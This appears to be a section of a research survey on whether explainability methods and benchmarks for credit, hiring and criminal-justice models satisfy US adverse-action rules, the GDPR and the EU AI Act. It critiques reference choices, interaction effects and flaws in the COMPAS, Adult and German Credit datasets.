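### How good the reference applicant should be

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. They describe a common practice of using the best or nearly the best value of every feature, and suggest that something like the median would be more reasonable. Another option is the approved profile closest to the applicant, which shows the smallest change that would have led to approval. But they point out that the exact position of the approval line is uncertain, because the lender estimates it from data, and that a different reference for each applicant would be harder to explain to customers.

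Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purposes of the law favour a reference near the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the applicant should be compared with someone who qualifies, and the first official example uses people who only just passed. Congress also wanted notices to be instructive. The legislative history from 1976, quoted by Consumer Compliance Outlook in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, gives the example of applicants learning that a recent job change or too much existing debt counted against them. An applicant who is compared with an outstanding customer learns little about what it takes to qualify.

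The Wells Fargo figures support this argument. The applicant at 29.4% has log-odds of −0.88 and missed the approval line, at −1.10, by 0.22. The reference is at −4.12, so about 93% of the difference explained in the notice lies between the approval line and the reference. The applicant's three inquiries in the past year contribute 1.01, or about 0.34 each if their effect is roughly linear, as it appears to be in this model. One fewer inquiry would probably have been enough for approval, yet the notice would list credit history first.

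Profiles close to the line can still give different reasons, however. In the credit example, a profile with average utilisation, inquiries of −0.75 and a history of 1 also has log-odds of −1.1. Measured from this profile, the applicant's contributions are 0.2 for utilisation, 1.8 for inquiries and 1.5 for history, so the main reasons are inquiries and history. The other profile on the line gave utilisation and history.

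Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference near the line "in the direction of the denied applicant". If that means the nearest approved profile, the features would rank in the same order for every applicant refused by a logistic regression, which is a serious flaw. The shortest route to the line changes each feature in proportion to its slope, so each contribution is proportional to the slope squared. For the credit applicant, the contributions would be 1.85 for utilisation, 1.19 for inquiries and 0.46 for history. History would come last, although it is two standard deviations below average and the applicant's utilisation is close to normal.

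Averaging over many real people near the line avoids both problems. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives a formula for this, which computes the contributions against each of a set of approved applicants r and takes a weighted average:

$$C_j(x) = \sum_r \omega_r\, \phi_j(x, r)$$

φ is the Baseline Shapley contribution of factor j, and the weights ω add up to 1. In a model without interactions, φ is the difference between the applicant's term and the reference's. In that case, if the references are the people who only just passed, all weighted equally, the formula reproduces the first official example exactly. It also extends that example to neural networks and tree models, in which a factor has no score of its own. The paper adds that contributions can account for the whole difference in scores even when the set of references is inappropriate.

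### Two factors that do harm only together

Interactions raise a harder question, which Shanklin and colleagues illustrate with four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

Baseline Shapley divides the joint effect of credit history and utilisation equally. Credit history has an effect of 4 when utilisation is high and 0 when it isn't, so it gets the average, 2, and utilisation also gets 2. Late payments and inquiries score higher, so a notice with two reasons names them, although correcting either credit history or utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

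If the applicant is 3.5 above the approval line, correcting the utilisation figure alone would be enough for approval, but correcting only the late payments or only the inquiries would not.

Existing metrics differ on which notice is best. The next table scores three possible notices. "Removing" a factor means setting it to the approved reference's value. Replacing history with utilisation in the second row gives the same figures.

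| Factors named | Total Shapley contribution | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| History and late payments | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| History and utilisation | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The Wells Fargo notice scores best on sufficiency because late payments and inquiries do harm on their own. Naming late payments and one of the joint factors scores best on comprehensiveness. Choosing the two factors with the largest individual effects gives the last row, which scores poorly on comprehensiveness because correcting the second joint factor achieves nothing once the applicant has corrected the first.

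Shanklin and colleagues reject, as a general rule, ranking factors by what happens when each one is corrected alone. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice of an applicant who has both. The Shapley value at least assigns half the penalty to each. They conclude that the law leaves the treatment of joint effects open, and that a lender using the Shapley ranking still has to justify choosing what to tell an applicant by dividing up responsibility.

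The example depends on the notice being short. A notice with four reasons, which the official interpretation allows, would name all four factors. Real models have more than four factors, so the problem can still occur. A lender could reduce it by checking whether correcting any unnamed factor would have changed the decision and, if so, adding that factor to the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues also work out which metric the Wells Fargo procedure implicitly maximises. It is a version of faithfulness correlation that counts how many of the factors named in the notice are in each random group, instead of adding up attributions. The groups have to follow a particular distribution. With m factors, a group D has probability proportional to

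$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

With four factors, this resets one factor 36% of the time, two 27% and three 36%. Among notices of the same length, those with the largest total Shapley contribution always get the highest correlation. A lender that tested its Wells Fargo notices on this metric would therefore get the best possible result every time and learn nothing about whether the notices suit applicants.

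### Tests of commercial tools

Many lenders would buy software for this instead of writing their own. FinRegLab, a US non-profit that tests financial technology, evaluated such products with two Stanford professors. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) covers tools from Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI, and several open-source tools. The 2023 edition updates an April 2022 version and adds an analysis of how banks could use the tools to manage the risks of their models.

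The team applied the tools to a range of underwriting models it had built for the study. According to FinRegLab, one of its methods was to apply several tools to the same question about the same model and check whether the results were consistent. The study is closer to a lender's situation than a test on images or wine quality, and it covers products that academic benchmarks such as OpenXAI leave out. Because lenders were not using these models, the study can't show how often real notices are wrong.

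Consistency between tools is also hard to interpret as a measure of legal accuracy. If one tool compares the credit applicant with all applicants and another uses people who only just passed, the two would give different main reasons, though the official interpretation accepts both comparisons. Tools that all used an outstanding customer as the reference could agree with one another and still give the applicant little information about the approval cutoff. A consistency test is more informative if the tools use the same reference and feature groups, because any remaining disagreement must then come from how they calculate contributions or from random error.

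### What European law asks for

The European Union has two relevant rights, and neither is a right to a list of reasons. Its data protection law, the GDPR, gives people subject to a fully automated decision a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which arose after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract following an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

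The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A US notice doesn't have to describe the effect of such a change. The credit applicant's contributions would not show that effect, but running the model again with fewer inquiries would.

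The second right is in the EU's AI Act. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that are based on the output of a "high-risk" system and have legal or similarly significant effects. It gives people who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights the right to ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The trade body Leaseurope notes that systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk. Systems used in employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice do too, so this right covers hiring and court decisions that the US credit rules don't.

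The right in Article 86 of the AI Act seems to be formally in force but probably has little practical effect until December 2027. The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. A law that the EU adopted that summer postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The postponement doesn't explicitly cover Article 86, but it does cover the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

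Even then, it may not apply to many models for years. Under the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act will apply to high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A bank that doesn't significantly change the design of its existing credit model might never have to explain a decision under Article 86, though the GDPR would still require an explanation if the decision was fully automated.

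Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An essay from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this makes it secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 mainly extends the right to decisions in which a person used a model's output but made the final choice.

### Matching metrics to duties

Each of these duties implies a different claim that one could test.

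| Duty | What to check | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| US: name only factors that the model scored | Whether the model uses each named factor | Change the factor in many applications and see if any score moves |
| US: name the principal reasons | Whether these factors put the applicant furthest behind people who only just passed | Feature agreement for the top four, with contributions as the known answer |
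| US: help applicants find errors and improve | Whether correcting a named factor would lower the predicted risk | Comprehensiveness, for each factor separately and for all of them together |
| GDPR: explain how different data would have changed the result | Whether the stated change really alters the decision | Run the model on the changed application |
| AI Act: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | How much the score influenced the person who decided | No standard metric |

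Only the second row closely resembles an existing benchmark score, and it requires further choices if the model has interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer's tests on additive models are the closest match, because their known answers are the model's terms. A lender would have to measure those terms relative to people who only just passed, and count errors in the first four factors instead of the whole list. For a neural network, the lender would first have to decide how to divide joint effects, and the official interpretation contains no guidance on this.

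PGI is a poor match for any of these duties because it favours features to which the prediction is most sensitive and ignores whether the prediction rises or falls. In the Wells Fargo example, it could give a high score to an explanation that ranks balances highly for the applicant with the highest risk, even though balances helped that applicant and would be a wrong reason for refusal.

No rule considered here requires similar applicants to get similar reasons, so the usual stability scores don't measure compliance either. But a notice that changes when the lender reruns the software is a legal problem. In Hwang and colleagues' German Credit example, one applicant got two lists of three features with none in common, so if either list contains the principal reasons, the other omits them.

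A faithful explanation of the score covers only part of what people can ask for under the AI Act. If a recruiter sees a model's ranking and then rejects an applicant after reading the CV, SHAP can explain the ranking but not how much it influenced the rejection. Measuring that would require comparing the recruiter's decisions with and without the ranking.

Whether an explanation is clear and meaningful also depends on who receives it. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations under Article 86 to enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Researchers could test whether explanations do this by giving people a credit file with a planted mistake that led to a refusal, along with a notice produced by one of several explainers, and counting how many people find the mistake.

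## Whether benchmark datasets stand for real decisions in court, hiring and lending

Most of the benchmark scores described so far come from models that researchers trained on public data. No court, employer or lender used these models for decisions. Fairness research also relies heavily on a few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field, counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit, while more than 100 other datasets appeared only once.

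An explanation can be faithful to a model trained on poor data. Data quality matters more when people use the benchmark result to choose an explainer for a different model, or read the explanations as facts about defendants, job applicants or borrowers.

### COMPAS records and the COMPAS tool

COMPAS is a commercial risk score, and the data ProPublica collected to investigate it usually goes by the same name. The journalists combined scores, jail records and court records for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. A benchmark such as OpenXAI trains a new model on these records and evaluates explanations of that model, not of the commercial tool.

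A model trained on ProPublica's data can't use all the inputs that COMPAS uses. COMPAS relies on a survey of more than 130 questions, and its developer says that several of its factors are missing from ProPublica's data. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quotes a survey question about whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood. If the answer raised a defendant's official score, an explanation of the benchmark's model could not reveal it. The explanation might instead name a feature that correlates with the answer, such as the number of earlier arrests.

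Some researchers train their model to predict the tool's risk category instead of a new arrest. This brings the model closer to the tool, but the model still lacks some of the tool's inputs.

ProPublica's file also contains an error that went unnoticed for three years. The journalists collected arrests up to the end of March 2016, so they had two full years of data only for people scored by April 1, 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists applied this cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. The file of 7,214 people therefore includes 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded. The two-year reoffending rate is 45.1% in the file and 36.2% after Barenstein's correction.

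The error probably affects contributions more than coefficients. If the extra people resemble the other reoffenders, correcting the file would hardly change a logistic regression's coefficients but would lower its intercept by about 0.37, reducing a predicted risk of 50% to about 41%. The average defendant would also have fewer earlier arrests, so earlier arrests would contribute slightly more to everyone else's score relative to that average.

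Bao and colleagues raise problems that correcting the dataset cannot solve. The data record new arrests, not new offences, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. Bao and colleagues also cite research in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had designated as Black. This inconsistency weakens any comparison of explanation quality between racial groups. An explanation method can still faithfully describe how a model predicts arrests, but a reader would be wrong to treat its attributions as causes of crime.

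A score is also only one part of a court's decision. Most US jurisdictions leave the final decision to the judge, though Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically. The meaning of "high risk" also varies between tools. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted probability of a new arrest for people in that category ranged from 10% to 42%. An explanation of why a defendant counts as high risk needs to use the right threshold, but researchers who train their own model for a benchmark have to make up a threshold themselves.

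Relying on a single model is another source of error. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on fairness datasets had "radically different" error rates for different groups. Combining many models on COMPAS reduced the gap in false positive rates between groups to 1.8–3%. Gaps in explanation quality measured on one or two trained models may be just as unstable.

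### Adult contains no hiring decisions

The Adult dataset comes from a March 1994 US household survey. It doesn't record whether anyone applied for a job or how an employer judged them.

Researchers still use the Adult dataset to test hiring tools. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) treats an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance a candidate, and counts education, weekly hours and type of employer as merits. Weekly hours in Adult are the hours someone works in a job they already have, which a recruiter would not normally score.

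Barach's method gives each person the protected characteristics of the favoured group and runs the model again. The size of the change in score identified biased decisions with an area under the curve of 0.963, where 0.5 is chance. However, Barach defines a biased decision as one that flips under this same swap, so much of the agreement follows from the definition. The result provides little evidence of how the method would perform on a real recruitment system.

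Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the data to its source and found that the income threshold of $50,000 is unusually high. In 1994, it was at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for all of them. A standard logistic regression classified 92.7% of women correctly, compared with 85% of people overall.

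The income threshold in Adult could affect the gaps in explanation quality that Agarwal and colleagues found between men and women, because PGU depends on the model's confidence and the threshold affects how confident the model is about women. Ding and colleagues found that fairness measures varied substantially as they moved the threshold from about $6,000 to $70,000, though they didn't test explanations. If a gap appears only at $50,000, it would be a poor guide to any other decision.

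They also built replacements for Adult from a much larger census survey. The table gives the accuracy on the 2018 data of a boosted-tree model and of always predicting the more common answer.

| Task | What the model predicts | More common answer | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Having a job | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Having public health insurance | 70.2% | 78.5% |
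| ACSTravelTime | A commute of more than 20 minutes | 56.3% | 65.0% |
| ACSMobility | Living at the same address as a year ago | 73.6% | 75.7% |

ACSIncome and ACSEmployment would suit the remove-and-retrain test better than Adult does. On Ding and colleagues' reconstruction of Adult, boosted trees are right 86.4% of the time, only about 10 points better than predicting a low income for everyone. The gap is almost 17 points on ACSIncome and 22 on ACSEmployment, so accuracy can fall further when the test removes important features. On ACSMobility the gap is only 2 points, so the test would be nearly useless there.

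Each task also comes in 255 versions, one for each of five years in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in another, both accuracy and fairness changed unpredictably. Benchmark designers could use these versions to check whether their ranking of explainers holds across populations.

Even so, census data don't record hiring decisions. The ACSEmployment task is to predict whether someone has a job, which also depends on whether they want one. Ding and colleagues offer the data for comparing algorithms, not for studying discrimination in employment.

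### Tests on recruitment data

No public benchmark appears to compare explainers such as LIME and SHAP on real hiring decisions, though several studies have part of what one would need.

The largest set of real applications is in *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026), which applies SHAP to 172,242 applications on an AI hiring platform. Three firms' models predict whether a new employee will stay for 90 days, using scores from seven areas of an assessment. The firms' rankings of the seven areas by importance had an average correlation of only 0.293. The signed contributions of a single area had an average correlation of −0.067 across applications, so whether an area raised an applicant's score at one firm was almost no guide to whether it did at another. The study compares firms, not explainers, so it can't show how much of the disagreement comes from SHAP. But it gives good reason to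 doubt that the results of a test on one employer's model would apply to another's.

Other researchers with real data have studied different questions. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a job recommender built on a large recruitment agency's private records. Its developers tested the recommendations and left the explanations for future work. In *FairJob*, Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone (2024) released anonymised job-advertising data for fairness research. The data cover which adverts people see before anyone applies. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports field experiments with real job seekers, some of whom saw explanations. The experiments measured clicks and applications, which can show that people responded to an explanation but not that it was correct.

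Tests with known answers use invented candidates. *RankingSHAP* (2024) tests explanations of a ranking model on a made-up talent search, in which candidates differ in experience, skills, university, grades and whether they meet the job's minimum requirements. The researchers define the model, so they can check whether an explainer identifies the features the model uses. A real recruitment system may behave quite differently, which is the usual weakness of tests with known answers.

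Many employers now screen résumés with language models, which take text instead of a table of features. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) explains how GPT-4.1-nano picked out IT workers from synthetic résumés. Its explanations can also assign importance to a candidate's race, gender and political orientation, although the model was given only the résumé summary. These scores can reveal associations worth investigating, but they don't show that the model used race.

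*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) creates screening tasks with known correct decisions, because real recruitment data has no definitive right answers. The tasks test decisions, but a similar design could test explanations. Researchers could remove one required qualification from a résumé, confirm that restoring it reverses the rejection, and check whether the explanation includes the missing qualification. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) addresses a closely related question about the reasons the model itself gives.

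Researchers also have less of a legal standard to test explanations against in hiring than in lending. Regulation B requires creditors to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but it doesn't cover jobs. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, another US law, requires employers to send an adverse action notice when they reject someone because of a consumer report, such as a background check, but not to give specific reasons. New York City's Local Law 144, as Barach summarises it, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit reports and compares the share of each group that the tool selects, but it doesn't explain why the tool rejected a particular candidate. In the EU, *OKRA* (2025) calls explainability a legal requirement for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the AI Act's rules for those uses don't apply until December 2027. Until then, candidates mainly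 have the GDPR's right for people subject to fully automated decisions.

### German Credit and the missing refusals

German Credit comes from a real bank, but its loans date from 1973 to 1975. The corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), warns of "severe errors" in the original's description of its codes. One error reverses the codes for whether the borrower was a foreign worker, so the original description implies that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German.

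This kind of error is particularly harmful to explanations. The model uses the codes as numbers, so its predictions, PGI and agreement scores are the same with either description, and a benchmark can't detect the mistake. But an explanation that correctly assigns importance to this feature will describe a German borrower as a foreign worker.

The error about sex can't be corrected because German Credit combines sex and marital status in one feature, and single men have the same code as women who are or have been married. Dai and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Van den Bulck and colleagues all compared men with women on this dataset. Unless researchers drop everyone with the shared code, at least one of the groups must include both sexes. A gap between the groups may therefore have more to do with marital status than sex, and a real difference between men and women may not show up.

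The mix of borrowers is artificial too. Whoever drew the sample deliberately included extra bad loans, so 300 of the 1,000 went bad. Predicting "good" for every loan would be right 70% of the time. If OpenXAI's test set has the same mix, both of its models do worse than that, with accuracies of 64% and 61.5%, and no lender would have a reason to use them.

The data also leave out refused applicants, to whom a lender must send notices, because the bank could observe repayment only for loans it granted. The LendingClub file used in benchmarks likewise covers only loans the platform issued, and a model trained on it predicts repayment, not approval. A lender that applies such a model to all applicants has to score people unlike any in the training data, and those people are the most likely to need an explanation.

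Leaving out refused applicants also changes the reference. In the three-feature credit model, suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and the lender grants loans only when the log-odds of default are below −1.1. The average borrower then has utilisation of −0.99, inquiries of −0.80 and a history of 0.50. The refused applicant's contributions change as follows:

| Reference | Utilisation | Inquiries | Years of history |
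|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Average of borrowers who got a loan | 1.19 | 1.84 | 1.25 |

Utilisation goes from a minor factor to one almost as large as history. Both sets of contributions are correct, but only the first uses the average of all applicants, which is one of the comparisons in the official US interpretation. A benchmark that computes contributions from a file of granted loans implicitly uses the second.

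### ExplainBench

*ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) is an open-source framework for comparing explainers on COMPAS, Adult and LendingClub, so it has the problems of all three datasets. Afful describes LendingClub as data on "loan approvals", although the file the paper cites contains only issued loans. Afful also says that no open benchmark existed for explanations on fairness-critical data, but OpenXAI had been available since 2022.

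The framework covers SHAP, LIME and DiCE. DiCE searches for several counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the applicant that would get a different decision, and doesn't produce attributions. For the credit applicant, one counterfactual lowers inquiries from 1.5 to −1 and utilisation from 0.2 to −1.3, which brings the log-odds from 2.4 to the approval line at −1.1.

Afful names three metrics: fidelity, stability and sparsity, which is the number of features in an explanation. The paper gives no formulas, which matters because the three methods return different things. LIME fits a simple model whose predictions one can compare with the original model's, but a counterfactual is just another applicant and makes no predictions. Sparsity is easier to compute for all three, but it depends heavily on settings. The counterfactual above uses two features and SHAP's explanation uses three,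 while LIME lists as many as the user asks for.

Sections 4 and 5 of the posted paper are the discussion and conclusion, although the introduction lists them as case studies and a quantitative evaluation. Neither section contains scores, and neither does the package's download page, PyPI's *Explainbench*. The page lists disparate impact, fidelity and consistency as the metrics, which only partly matches the paper. The source file for version 0.1.1 is 8.6 kB, far too small to hold the datasets that the page describes as preloaded.

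ExplainBench may save researchers some programming, but it provides no evidence about which explainer works best on these or any other datasets, so papers should not cite this benchmark for results.

### What public data are good for

Public datasets have advantages. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that the three most popular ones come from human processes, include protected attributes and have outcomes that differ between groups. Public datasets also let researchers compare new and old methods on the same cases. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) still uses COMPAS to compare its results with those of an earlier method, but warns that the data contain no reliable ground truth.

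Benchmark datasets are also easier to access. Bao and colleagues explain that building the relationships needed to obtain criminal justice data can take years, and that agencies often restrict what researchers may share. Few people could check a result that depended on such data. Bao and colleagues still advise against using COMPAS as a generic example, because readers may mistake a technical result for a finding about courts. They recommend well-designed simulations instead.

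Public datasets work well as a first filter for explainers. If an explainer is tested against the quantity it claims to measure and gives the wrong signs for a logistic regression trained on German Credit, replacing the old loans and wrong labels with better data won't fix it. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about how the explainer would perform in practice, because a lender's model may have hundreds of correlated inputs and a court's tool may depend on survey answers that the public dataset lacks.

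A more representative test would run on the model the institution uses, with the version and threshold in force when it made the decisions. Testers could do this by submitting altered cases. Replacing each of 23 features in turn for 1,000 applicants takes only 24,000 runs, including one on each unaltered application. FinRegLab's study of lending tools came closer to this than academic benchmarks do, but it used underwriting models built for the study.

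The test would also need a sample of everyone the model scored, including rejected applicants, with missing values left as they were. The institution would have to disclose the reference and feature groups used in its explanations, because an auditor who picked a different reference could mark correct reasons as wrong. To cover the whole decision, the auditor would need to know what the judge, recruiter or loan officer saw besides the score.

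Institutions are unlikely to publish all this because of privacy and trade secrets. An independent auditor could run the test on the institution's computers and publish the code, settings and scores without the records. The auditor should repeat the test when the model or the population changes. Ding and colleagues found that a model trained on 2014 census data gradually lost accuracy on data from later years, and an explainer's score from the first year might not hold either.
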